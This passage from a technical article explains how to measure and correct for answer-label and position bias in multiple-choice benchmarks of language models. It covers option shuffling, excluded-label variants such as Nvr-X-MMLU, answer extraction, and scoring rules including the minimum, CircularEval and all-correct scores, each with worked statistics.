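| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.49 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.99 | 49.7 | 46.0 |

The method seems to lower accuracy by 1 to 5 points, but much of this drop may reflect inflated scores with letters. On every benchmark except GPQA, the examples again pointed to the position of the correct answer. When Nowak and colleagues repeated CommonsenseQA with the examples left unchanged, the models averaged 73.9% with letters and 74.3% with dashes. The apparent loss of 4.6 points disappeared, and the variance ratio rose to about a third. Phi-4 still lost 3.9 points with dashes, while a DeepSeek model gained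 9.5.

The threefold reduction did not extend to MMLU-Pro, where the method brought no reduction on average and several models became less steady. Nowak and colleagues state that they did not try to remove position preference, so a tester who uses dashes still needs a balanced set of orderings. The choice of symbol also matters a little. Identical labels gave steadier results than distinct ones, and a dash is safer than "X", which may suggest a wrong answer.

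### Questions that do not survive shuffling

Some questions stop making sense when their options are reordered. "All of the above" only works in last place, and "both A and B" refers to letters that now belong to other options. Human tests have the same problem, and a user writing in Canvas Community's *Option to set or turn off shuffle answers at question level* asked the makers of a classroom quiz program for a way to exempt such questions from shuffling. Hanna and Feng found in their sample that MMLU has enough of these questions to distort results.

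Most of these questions are easy to repair. "All of the above" can become "all of these answers", and "both A and B" can become "both hydrogen and helium". A search for single capital letters in the option texts finds most references to labels, but it also finds "vitamin A" and "hepatitis B", so a person has to check the results. Options such as "I and II only" usually refer to numbered statements in the question and can move freely. If the tester can't repair a question, they should remove it from every version, including the original, so that all scores cover the same questions.

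Remapping can put numerical options out of order. Gupta and colleagues report that more than 95% of MMLU questions (presumably of those whose options can be ordered) originally listed their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Guides for human tests recommend this because a random order may add needless difficulty for weaker students. Gupta and colleagues saw the largest relative drops in problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics and suspected that models also benefit from logical order, but guessing again explains most of the drop. Gemma-7B fell from 38.9% to 22.2% in those subjects, and subtracting a quarter of its original error rate from its original score already predicts 23.6%.

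Only the original order and its reversal keep a list of numbers fully sorted. A cyclic shift breaks the sequence at one point, as in 1, 2, 3, 0. Testers can report numerical questions separately and check whether the original order scores higher than the three shifted versions. If it does, the difference may come from the loss of logical order or the model's memory of the published question, as well as from label preference.

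### Keeping track of the key

The safest way to build the versions is to give each option a permanent identifier, such as its text or a number, and to store the order of the options in each prompt with the model's reply. A program can then translate the letter in the reply back to an option. The same records work for excluded-label variants.

The translation is easy to get backwards because the pattern BCDA can mean either that label A now shows the old option B or that the old option A has moved to label B. Hydrogen, the old option A, ends up at D in the first case and at B in the second. OpenCompass' *CircularEval*, a documentation page for an open-source testing package, says that in its key-updating function the pattern D, A, B, C means the original option A is now D. If two parts of a program follow different conventions, the key is wrong in two of the four cyclic shifts, and a perfect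 model scores 50%. Swaps, reversals and the shift CDAB come out the same under both conventions, so testing only those orders won't reveal the mistake.

Two dummy models catch most errors of this kind. The first finds the correct answer's text in the finished prompt and returns the letter in front of it, so it should score 100% on every version. The second always returns A and should score exactly 25% over the four shifts. The prompts should also be checked for blank options. In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) changed its testing software, Inspect, to reject blank options because they shifted the answer letters.

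### Extracting the answer

A remapped test depends on identifying the model's choice in every version. A missed answer counts as an error in the score and as a changed choice in the flip rate. Molfese and colleagues found that pattern-matching missed the answer in 8.2% of replies when eight small models reasoned step by step on a corrected subset of MMLU, but in only 0.6% when the prompt required a fixed format.

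Sometimes the letter and the text in a reply disagree, as in "Answer: C. bank" when "bank" is option B. The human readers in that study marked such replies as invalid. These replies are especially important when testing for label preference, because scoring by letter alone and scoring by text alone would credit the model with different options. It is best to extract both and report how often they conflict.

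Using a second language model to extract the answer can introduce new errors. Molfese and colleagues wrote 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the last line named another. The better of two extraction models recognised only 1.9% of them as invalid. When replies committed to no option, the extraction models often chose one anyway, in up to 96.9% of cases, and on some tests the larger model's choice was correct up to 89.9% of the time. That model was answering the question itself, so its own knowledge and label preferences could affect the score.

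Matching texts by similarity has a related weakness, because it always picks the closest option, however poor the match. Nowak and colleagues found that the choice of similarity model made little difference on CommonsenseQA, where the options are short everyday phrases. Options that differ by one digit or the word "not" would be harder to tell apart. For these it is safer to look for an exact match first and have a person check the remaining replies. Most models in the study answered in the requested form more than 95% of the time, but two DeepSeek models did so in only 73% and 84% of replies.

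### Solved examples in the prompt

Solved examples in the prompt can undo the remapping of the questions by indicating where the correct answer is. When Nowak and colleagues tested models with letter labels on CommonsenseQA, the models scored 5.4 points higher if the examples pointed to the correct answer's position than if the examples were left unchanged. A tester who moves every correct answer to A for a placement run should therefore leave the examples as they were.

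With four examples, each label can be correct once. With the usual five, one label has to be correct twice, and the tester can vary which label this is from question to question. The order of the examples should also vary, so that the last one doesn't always have the same answer. For models that follow instructions well, dropping the examples is simpler.

### What testing software does by default

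Common tools leave much of this to the tester. According to UK AISI's *Solvers*, Inspect can shuffle the options when it loads the questions and automatically update the answer key, but only if the tester turns shuffling on. A fixed seed makes the shuffle repeatable. UK AISI's reference page, *inspect_ai.solver*, lists only one built-in scorer that works with Inspect's multiple-choice format, so a tester who wants to read answers differently has to write a scorer.

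OpenCompass can cyclically shift the answer options, but the tester must set this up for each dataset. It uses four shifts by default and can use all 24 orders instead. It reports accuracy in the original order, average accuracy over the versions, and the share of questions answered correctly in all versions or in at least a chosen number of them. Its worked example uses the C-Eval benchmark and shifts the validation and test questions but not the development questions. If a tester takes solved examples from the development questions, any imbalance in their answer letters stays the same in every version.

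GPQA's data file stores the correct answer separately from the three wrong ones, so the options must be shuffled. A settings file for Inspect on Hugging Face lists the correct answer last, as D, and turns shuffling on. Without shuffling, a model that always answers D would score 100%. The file also sets the test to run four times. Inspect shuffles when it loads the data, so the repeats probably all use the same order. If so, they measure run-to-run variation and not the effect of order.

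The GPQA loader in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.eval_datasets.gpqa* shuffles each question's answer options once and finds the correct answer's new position by searching for its text. It doesn't set a random seed, so two models tested in separate runs get the options in different orders. A tester comparing them should save the orders from the first run and reuse them in the second.

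## Building variants in which the correct answer never carries a given label

Nvr-X-MMLU, which Moore and colleagues released in November 2024, consists of four copies of MMLU that each keep the correct option away from one label, whereas the versions described so far move it to every label in turn. In the Nvr-A copy (for "never A"), the correct option is always at B, C or D. Nvr-B, Nvr-C and Nvr-D avoid the other three labels in the same way. A model that answers A whenever it is unsure gets all of those guesses wrong in Nvr-A, so its score there should drop.

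### How to build the four copies

To build Nvr-A, a program goes through MMLU one question at a time.

1. It marks the correct option.
2. It shuffles the four options at random.
3. If the marked option is now at A, it shuffles again, and repeats this until the marked option is somewhere else.
4. It stores the question, the options in their new order and the new key.

Of the 24 possible orders, 18 keep the correct option off A, and the program is equally likely to end on any of those 18. The correct option is therefore equally likely to be at B, C or D, and the wrong options fill the remaining places at random. The published pseudocode removes the marks before it stores the question and doesn't save the new key, so anyone who reimplements it has to add a step that saves the key.

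The question about the most common element among the Jovian planets might come out like this.

| Label | Nvr-A | Nvr-B | Nvr-C | Nvr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carbon | Hydrogen | Oxygen | Hydrogen |
| B | Oxygen | Carbon | Helium | Oxygen |
| C | Hydrogen | Oxygen | Carbon | Helium |
| D | Helium | Helium | Hydrogen | Carbon |
| Key | C | A | D | A |

The correct option, hydrogen, is labelled A in two of the four copies and B in none, so a model that always answers A gets this question right twice. These imbalances average out over thousands of questions, but only one question in nine will have its correct option appear under all four labels.

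To fix this, the tester draws a number from 1 to 3 for each question and, in each copy, puts the correct option that many labels after the excluded one, going back to A after D. If the number is 2, the correct option is at C in Nvr-A, D in Nvr-B, A in Nvr-C and B in Nvr-D. The correct answers in each copy are still spread evenly over three labels, and across the four copies each question has its correct option at each label once.

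The four cyclic shifts of a question also put the correct option at each label once. A tester who has already run them can sort the saved answers into the four variants by the same rule, without calling the model again.

Questions with an option such as "all of the above" need to be fixed first, as in any reshuffled test. *When Benchmarks are Targets* did this by checking and editing three MMLU subjects by hand (college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts). In excluded-label variants, these questions affect some copies more than others. A correct "all of the above" is never the last option in Nvr-D, but it is last a third of the time in the other copies. In Hanna and Feng's sample, 3.6% of MMLU questions had a correct answer of this type. If a model could answer them only when that option came last, its Nvr-D score would be about 1.2 points too low compared with the other copies.

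### What each variant should score

In Nvr-A, the correct option is at B, C and D a third of the time each. A guess therefore succeeds with probability (p_B + p_C + p_D)/3, which equals (1 − p_A)/3. Adding the questions the model knows gives its expected accuracy, a, when the excluded label is X:

a_X = k + (1 − k) × (1 − p_X)/3.

For a test with n options per question, the 3 becomes n − 1. The formula is easiest to check on models with no knowledge of the answers, for which k = 0.

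| Guessing habit | Nvr-A | Nvr-B, Nvr-C and Nvr-D | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Never A, the others equally | 33.3% | 22.2% | 25% |
| All four labels equally | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The model in the middle row never picks A, which is the correct label for a third of the questions in Nvr-B. For the other two thirds, the correct label is C or D, and the model picks it a third of the time because it chooses among three labels. It therefore answers 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 of the questions correctly, or 22.2%.

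The average in the last column doesn't depend on the habit. For any k it is k + (1 − k)/4, the same as with cyclic shifts, and subtracting it from the formula for one variant gives

a_X − average = (1 − k) × (1/4 − p_X)/3.

A variant therefore scores below the average exactly when the model guesses its excluded label more than a quarter of the time. A low Nvr-A score suggests that the model prefers A, and a high one suggests that it avoids A. If a model favours two labels, both of their variants score low, so comparing each score with the average is safer than looking only for a single outlier.

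A preference for a label is easier to see than avoidance of it. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers, which makes its average score 55%. Its Nvr-A score falls 15 points to 40% if it always guesses A on the rest, but rises only 5 points to 60% if it never guesses A. The effects differ because p_A can be as much as 0.75 above an even share but only 0.25 below it. Some models in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* seldom chose D, so they would do best on Nvr-D.

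### The 2024 results

Moore and colleagues tested five models on the four variants and the original MMLU. They gave the models no solved examples and read each answer from the first token. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Model | Nvr-A | Nvr-B | Nvr-C | Nvr-D | Original MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | 33.6 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 23.1 |
| LLaMA 2 | 31.4 | 39.8 | 34.6 | 41.7 | 34.8 |
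| LLaMA 3 | 56.0 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 62.9 | 57.4 |
| Mistral | 27.3 | 44.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 | 39.3 |
| SOLAR | 50.3 | 62.5 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 |

All five models did worst on Nvr-A, and Moore and colleagues take the lowest of the four accuracies as a model's score. GPT-2 matches the always-A row of the previous table almost exactly. Mistral, which looks moderately good on the original test, scored 17 to 24 points lower on Nvr-A than on the other variants. Moore and colleagues report that SOLAR and the two LLaMA models have a slight preference for A and are largely consistent across the variants.

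These results are now mainly of historical interest. The largest of the five models, SOLAR, has 10.7 billion parameters. Moore and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test bigger models or to put five solved examples in the prompt, which is the most common way to run MMLU. But the table still illustrates well how to read such variants, and it contains more information than is obvious from its columns.

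### Converting the scores into placement accuracies

In Nvr-A, a third of the correct options are at B, a third at C and a third at D. Its accuracy is therefore the mean of the placement accuracies at those labels. Writing r for placement accuracy,

a_A = (r_B + r_C + r_D)/3.

Each r appears in three of the four variants with a weight of one third, so the four a values have the same sum as the four r values. Since 3 × a_A is that sum without r_A, subtracting it leaves r_A. The same works for every label:

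r_X = (a_A + a_B + a_C + a_D) − 3 × a_X.

This calculation assumes only that the options are placed at random and that the language model behaves the same way in every variant, not that the know-or-guess model holds. For Mistral the sum is 1.698, so its placement accuracy at A is 1.698 − 3 × 0.273 = 0.879. The next table gives the results for all five models, in percent. These figures are calculated from the published accuracies; Moore and colleagues didn't measure them directly.

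| Model | Correct option at A | At B | At C | At D | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 98.7 |
| LLaMA 2 | 53.3 | 28.1 | 43.7 | 22.4 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA 3 | 66.6 | 58.8 | 63.3 | 45.9 | 20.7 |
| Mistral | 87.9 | 36.3 | 29.4 | 16.2 | 71.7 |
| SOLAR | 82.1 | 45.5 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 36.6 |

Accuracy cannot be below zero, so GPT-2's −0.8 reflects sampling noise. If each variant contains the 14,042 questions of the MMLU test set, its accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The conversion combines four such accuracies, one with a weight of two, which raises the standard error to about 1 point.

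As a rough check, weighting the converted figures by how often each label is correct in MMLU predicts a score of 23.2% for GPT-2 on the original test, compared with its actual score of 23.1%. For the other models, the prediction is 0.9 to 1.7 points too high, possibly because questions whose published answer is D differ from those whose published answer is A.

The conversion reveals larger label preferences in the models that seemed consistent. LLaMA 2's variant scores lie within about 10 points of each other, but its placement accuracies differ by 31 points. Even LLaMA 3, the steadiest of the five, does 21 points better with the correct option at A than at D. Moore and colleagues called these preferences slight because each excluded-label variant averages over three labels, which makes differences between variants a third as large as those between direct placements. On a test with ten options,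 they would be a ninth as large.

When only the four totals are available, the shrinkage also reduces precision. Multiplying a difference between two variants by three multiplies its error by three, and a tester would need about nine times as many questions to make up for it. A tester who still has the individual answers can avoid this loss by grouping them by the label of the correct option and calculating the placement accuracies directly. Anyone who publishes excluded-label results should therefore publish the placement accuracies too.

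### Where the know-or-guess model breaks down

With four accuracies, a tester can solve for all four unknowns of the know-or-guess model. The average accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, where k is the share of answers the model knows, so k is (4 × average − 1)/3, or 23.3% for Mistral. A model that knows 23.3% of the answers should get at least that many right wherever the correct option is placed, but Mistral's placement accuracy at D is only 16.2%, a gap well beyond sampling noise. On some questions, Mistral evidently had enough knowledge to pick the right option at A but not at D, much like Phi-3-mini on the radiator question.

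Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shows a similar shortfall. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when Jeong and colleagues put the correct answers only at the positions the model chose least often. If the original key was roughly balanced, 67.0% corresponds to a k of 56%, and lost guesses alone could not have taken the score below that. The lower score shows how much this model loses at its least favoured positions. Jeong and colleagues go too far in treating the fall as evidence that the original score was inflated, because a balanced key already prevents a preferred position from raising the total.

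In a follow-up study, *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) let Llama 3.1 8B reason about each MMLU question and then asked it about each option separately, a method called counterfactual prompting. The model never chose D, so its placement accuracy at D would be zero under those conditions, whatever it knew. Yet it had ranked D second, behind A, on a prompt with four identical options. A tester therefore can't rely on such a prompt to decide which label to exclude, and should build all four variants.

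### Placing the correct option according to the model's preferences

One way to prevent lucky guesses is to never put the correct answer under a given label. SCOPE, a 2025 method by Jeong and colleagues, applies a milder version in which the correct answer seldom appears at positions the model prefers. It measures the model's position preferences with random letter strings, then places each correct option at random, with the probability of each position inversely proportional to the model's preference for it.

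If a model guesses A 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% of the time each, SCOPE would put the correct option at A in 4.5% of the questions and at each other position in 31.8%. A guess then succeeds 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% in Nvr-A and 25% with a balanced key. Jeong and colleagues prove that the success rate of guessing cannot exceed 1/n under SCOPE, whatever the model's preferences.

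The proof gives an upper limit, and models can fall well below it. A model that guesses evenly still succeeds 25% of the time. If it and the A-preferring model both know 40% of the answers, SCOPE gives them scores of 55.0% and 47.6%, a difference unrelated to knowledge. SCOPE also tests each model with a different answer key. Nvr-X-MMLU uses the same four keys for every model, and averaging over them gives both of these models 55%.

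### When a model can learn which label is excluded

The formula for a_X assumes that the model guesses in the same way in every variant. This is reasonable if each question comes in its own prompt with no solved examples, as in the 2024 experiment. The assumption may fail if the tester takes solved examples from the variant itself. In an Nvr-A prompt, none of those examples would have the answer A, and a model could learn from them that A is never right.

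Such a model would guess among three labels and be right a third of the time, however it divides its guesses among them. If it does this in every variant, all four accuracies become k + (1 − k)/3, which at k = 0.4 is 60% instead of 55%. More seriously, the four scores are now equal, so a tester would conclude that the model has no label preference, even if it has a strong one on an ordinary test. Converting the scores would not help, since that would also give 60% at every label.

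A few examples are weak evidence that a label is excluded. If the key is random and there are four options, a given label will be missing from five examples 24% of the time. With 80 examples, this would almost never happen by chance. In *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 models 80 solved arithmetic questions with five options, followed by a question whose answer was E. In one condition, each label was correct in 16 examples. In the other, A to D were correct in 20 each and E in none. Both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model did clearly worse in the second condition, with a larger drop for the smaller model. The models' learned avoidance of E hurt them because E was the answer, but the same avoidance would help them in a variant where the excluded label is never correct.

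Fewer examples can be enough for small models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to sort descriptions into dog, cat, bird or fish after eight solved examples. When the examples included all four answers, the models labelled 78%, 78% and 92% of the dog descriptions correctly. When no example had the answer "dog", these figures fell to 1%, 44% and 46%. These were base models, which had no training in following instructions. The examples were also their main clue to which answers were possible, whereas a multiple-choice prompt prints all the letters next to the options, so leaving a letter out of the examples may well have a weaker effect.

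Larger models seem less easily misled by patterns in the answers, although most of the evidence comes from examples that all share one answer, a much more obvious pattern than a missing label. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the open model OLMo3-7B tended to copy the repeated answer, while the 32-billion-parameter version more often worked out the new question. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three medical examples with the answer B, then questions whose answer had a different label. The models wrongly chose B only 1 or 2% of the time. But the test had just 100 questions, and the models answered 86 to 92% of them correctly without any examples, so they had little need to guess.

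The difficulty of the questions also matters. Han and colleagues also used two-option questions, with up to 25 examples that all had the answer A and a final question with the answer B. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 36% to 6% on arithmetic, but only from 96% to 90% on science questions. The arithmetic figure is rough, since 36% is already below the 50% expected from guessing. Still, the difference suggests that a result from an easy test, such as the one with medical questions, may not hold on a hard one.

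Training on questions from a single variant carries a similar risk. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on two-option questions, then tested them on ten-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly from A to J. Both models chose A and B disproportionately often. Training on ten-option questions made their choices more even than before.

As in other remapped tests, the tester should leave out the solved examples or balance their answers, and here should also use the same examples in all four variants. An Nvr-A prompt can safely include an example whose answer is A, because the examples don't count towards the score. The tester should take the same care when revealing the correct answer after each question in a long conversation, because those answers act as examples for the questions that follow.

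To check whether a model has already learned the exclusion, a tester can run the four cyclic shifts with balanced examples and compare their average accuracy with the average over the variants. The two averages should agree if the model has not learned it. If the model has fully learned to avoid each excluded label, the average over the variants will be higher by (1 − k)/12, which is 5 percentage points at k = 0.4.

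## Scoring the variants: average, minimum or all correct

Once a model has answered every version of a test, its results form a table with one row per question and one column per version. There are several ways to turn this table into a single score, and they can rank the same models differently.

| Question | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
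| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

The average accuracy over the four versions is 62.5%. The minimum-over-variants score is the accuracy on the worst version, 50%. The all-correct score counts only questions that the model gets right in every version. Only Question 1 qualifies, so the score is 25%.

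A fourth score applies the all-correct rule to every order of the options, or 24 orders for a four-option question. A question counts only if the model answers it correctly in every order. Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) used this score in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*.

*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) calls the all-correct score "worst accuracy", which could be mistaken for the minimum. The minimum takes the worst result over whole versions of the test, while the all-correct score takes the worst result for each question. On the same set of versions, the all-correct score is never above the minimum, and the minimum is never above the average.

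### How much guessing adds to each score

The know-or-guess model gives the expected value of each score. The table compares a language model that guesses all four labels equally often with one that always guesses A, first when neither knows any answers and then when each knows half of them. The minimum is taken over the four excluded-label variants, and the all-correct score over the four cyclic shifts.

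| Score | Even guesser, k = 0 | Always A, k = 0 | Even guesser, k = 0.5 | Always A, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 25% | 25% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Minimum | 25% | 0% | 62.5% | 50% |
| All correct, four shifts | 0.4% | 0% | 50.2% | 50% |
| All correct, 24 orders | 0% (nearly) | 0% | 50% (nearly) | 50% |

Over the four shifts, the correct option appears once at each label. A guesser passes only by picking the correct label in all four, which happens with probability p_A × p_B × p_C × p_D. This product is largest, at 1/256, for a guesser that picks each label equally often, and it is zero if there is any label the guesser never picks. Under the know-or-guess model, the all-correct score is therefore within 0.4 percentage points of k, however the model guesses. With all 24 orders, a guesser that picks each label equally often passes with probability (1/4)^24, which is negligible.

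This arithmetic assumes that the model guesses by label and does so afresh for each version. A model that doesn't know the answer may instead pick an option because of its text and choose it in every version. On a quarter of those questions, that option will happen to be correct and the model will pass every version. Requiring correct answers on more versions does not remove this kind of luck.

Under the all-correct rule, the chance level also depends on the number of options. With one shift per option, a model that guesses uniformly at random passes 1 in 4 two-option questions, 1 in 27 three-option questions and 1 in 3,125 five-option questions. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) rejected the rule for this reason in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* and averaged over the shifts. In their video benchmark PEARL, Zheng and colleagues kept the rule but added options reading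 "None" until every question had four, so a model had to answer four versions of each question correctly. Questions with fewer real options are still easier to pass by guessing, because a model that ignores the "None" entries and guesses between two real options passes 1 time in 16.

### What the minimum measures

The minimum, which Moore and colleagues use as a model's score, comes from the variant that excludes the label the model guesses most often. If p_max is the probability of guessing that label, the accuracy formula for the variants gives

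minimum = k + (1 − k) × (1 − p_max)/3.

Since p_max lies between 1/4 and 1, the minimum lies between k and k + (1 − k)/4. At k = 0.5, the minimum is 62.5% for the even guesser and 50% for the model that always guesses A. Both know the same amount, so the 12.5-point difference comes only from how they guess.

The average of the four variants doesn't depend on the habit, so neither does their sum, which is 1 + 3k. Therefore

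k = (sum − 1)/3.

The sum is 4 × 0.625 = 2.5 for the even guesser and 0.5 + 3 × 0.667 = 2.5 for the model that always guesses A, so both give k = 0.5. With n options there are n variants, and the formula becomes k = (sum − 1)/(n − 1).

The result is the old correction for guessing, applied to an average instead of a single run. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it chance-adjusted accuracy in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*. They subtract the expected accuracy of random guessing, r, from the accuracy and divide by 1 − r, which also works for tests that mix questions with different numbers of options. On a balanced set of versions, guesses succeed at rate r even if the model picks some labels more often than others, which need not be true of a single run.

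Applied to the first-token results that Moore and colleagues published, the formula gives the last column of this table. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Minimum | Average | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 56.0 | 58.7 | 44.9 |
| SOLAR | 50.3 | 58.3 | 44.3 |
| LLaMA 2 | 31.4 | 36.9 | 15.8 |
| Mistral | 27.3 | 42.5 | 23.3 |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

Mistral beats LLaMA 2 by almost 6 points on the average, and also led on the original MMLU, but trails it by about 4 points on the minimum. SOLAR trails LLaMA 3 by 5.7 points on the minimum but by only 0.4 on the average, which is too small a difference to rank them. The estimates of k are best read as average accuracy with the expected gain from guessing removed. They should not be taken too literally, since Mistral scored below its own k when the correct option was at D.

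### For and against the minimum

Moore and colleagues argue that the minimum is a better measure of understanding than ordinary accuracy, because a model gains nothing on it by always choosing one letter. The minimum is also at least as close to k as the average is, whatever the model's guessing habit. The model reached at least this accuracy on all four variants, which matters to someone who will use it on multiple-choice questions whose answer key may not be balanced.

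However, the floor holds only for those four variants. Mistral's minimum was 27.3%, but its converted accuracy with every correct option at D was 16.2%. A tester who wants to know how much an unlucky answer key could lower a model's score should report the lowest placement accuracy instead.

A larger problem is that the minimum has no fixed chance level. A score of 20% could come from a model that guesses on every question, picking one label 40% of the time and each of the other three 20% of the time. It could also come from a model that can answer 20% of the questions and always picks A on the rest. The average distinguishes the two, because the first model averages 25% and the second 40%.

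Different models can also have their minimums on different variants, with different answer keys. For example, if one model prefers A and another prefers D, their minimums come from Nvr-A and Nvr-D. The average or k is therefore better for ranking models by knowledge. The minimum can help detect heavy dependence on one label, but the placement accuracies show this more directly.

### CircularEval

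The best-known all-correct rule is CircularEval, which Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *MMBench*, a test of models that answer questions about images. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly under every cyclic shift of the options.

The program can stop at the first mistake on a question. A model that guesses evenly needs only 1.3 calls on average for a question it doesn't know, so if it knows half the answers, it needs about 2.7 calls per question instead of 4. But the tester can then no longer calculate the average or the placement accuracies, so it is better to make all four calls if the budget allows.

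The next table compares accuracy on a single pass through the questions with the CircularEval score for some of the models in a 2024 revision of the study. The last column gives the value of k implied by the single-pass accuracy, which is the all-correct score we would expect if the only correct answers lost were lucky guesses. These predictions are slightly too high because they assume that every question has four options, and some have only two or three.

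| Model | One pass (%) | CircularEval (%) | Predicted from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 85.1 | 74.3 | 80.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1 | 76.4 | 80.1 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 78.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 75.8 | 67.2 | 67.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 73.7 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7 | 2.6 | 15.6 |

Liu and colleagues consider CircularEval's larger gaps between models an advantage. The two LLaVA models, for example, are 2.1 points apart on one pass and 4.7 points apart on CircularEval. Part of the increase comes from removing lucky guesses, which widens every gap on a four-option test by a third and would turn 2.1 points into 2.8. The remaining 1.9 points suggest that the smaller model's answers depend more on the order of the options.

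The order at the top also changes. InternLM-XComposer2 was slightly behind GPT-4v and Qwen-VL-Max on one pass, but finished first under all-correct scoring, nearly 5 points ahead of GPT-4v. Its score fell by almost exactly the amount expected from guessing. Refusals explain a little of GPT-4v's loss. It declined to answer in 1.8% of calls, mostly when asked to recognise celebrities, and a single refusal fails a question. Liu and colleagues estimate that if it had answered all of those correctly, its score on a separate set of questions would have risen from 74.3% to 76.2%. An all-correct score therefore depends on refusals and answer extraction as well as knowledge, and testers should report how many questions failed for these reasons.

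### The worst case over all orders

Zong and colleagues applied the stricter rule to MMLU, reading answers from the first token. They also published placement accuracies and CircularEval scores for the same models. The table compares k, calculated from the placement accuracies, with both strict scores for six of their eleven models, in percent.

| Model | Original test | k | Four shifts all correct | 24 orders all correct |
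|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.8 | 54.7 | 58.2 | 40.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.7 | 52.6 | 48.2 | 33.2 |
| InternLM-20B | 59.1 | 45.2 | 35.0 | 29.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 54.7 | 40.4 | 41.4 | 26.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.2 | 36.3 | 35.8 | 18.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40.9 | 21.1 | 27.3 | 6.2 |

The score over four shifts is sometimes above k and sometimes below it, but stays within 12 points of k for all eleven models. The score over 24 orders is 14 to 19 points below k for every model in the table. A fixed preference for certain labels can't explain this, because it would leave both scores close to k. Zong and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of the wrong options matters too, and their data support this. The published figures contain one inconsistency. MPT-7B scores 3.5% over all 24 orders but 2.4% over four of them, which is impossible if both scores come from the same answers.

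Zong and colleagues' claim that many models fall below chance is less convincing, because they compare scores over 24 orders with 25%, the accuracy of random guessing on a single run. A random guesser would score almost zero under their rule, so Llama-2-7B's 6.2% is well above chance. On BoolQ, which has two options and so only two orders, a random guesser would pass a quarter of the questions. Llama-2-7B passed 8.2%, which is below chance and suggests a strong preference for one option label or position.

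Testing every order also gives a model many more chances to fail. If a model gets a question right in 95% of orders and its failures are independent, it passes four orders 81% of the time and all 24 only 29%. The worst-case score is useful for showing that some order can mislead a model, but it is too severe as a measure of knowledge.

### Strict scoring in recent studies

In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about videos, with the options in ten different orders. Across 3,000 pooled questions (apparently 1,500 put to each of two Qwen models), the average accuracy was 56.0% and the all-correct score was 34.0%. They describe this 22-point gap as a measure of robustness, not capability.

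Guessing explains most of the gap. The questions have three, four or five options, and random guessing succeeds on about 25.4% of them, so an average of 56.0% corresponds to a k of about 41%. Losing credit for lucky guesses then accounts for roughly 15 of the 22 points. The other 7 come from questions on which the models did better than guessing but still failed in at least one order.

An all-correct score also depends on how many orders the tester tries. In the same study, the flip rate was 25.3% with two orders, 42.4% with four and 54.0% with ten. Each additional order raised the rate by less than the one before, but a score over ten orders is still not comparable with one over four. Anyone who publishes an all-correct score should report the number of orders.

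Averaging across orders is safer than relying on one, even when the tester only wants to rank models. On two of the three video benchmarks, InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL ranked the same way under nine of the ten orders and the opposite way under the other.

Cai and colleagues compared three scoring methods by running three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 on three tests of spatial reasoning. "Non-circular" is the accuracy on one run. "Soft circular" is the average over all cyclic shifts, which Li, Gao and colleagues had used. "Hard circular" is the all-correct score.

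| Test | Model | Non-circular (%) | Soft (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SITE | GPT-5 | 80.1 | 78.3 | 72.4 |
| SITE | GPT-5 mini | 75.9 | 69.1 | 58.3 |
| SITE | GPT-5 nano | 71.0 | 61.5 | 48.0 |
| MMSI | GPT-5 | 41.9 | 41.4 | 26.1 |
| MMSI | GPT-5 mini | 33.1 | 32.2 | 13.8 |
| MMSI | GPT-5 nano | 31.3 | 29.2 | 9.8 |
| CoreCognition | GPT-5 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 83.4 |
| CoreCognition | GPT-5 mini | 80.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 |
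| CoreCognition | GPT-5 nano | 72.3 | 72.4 | 66.8 |

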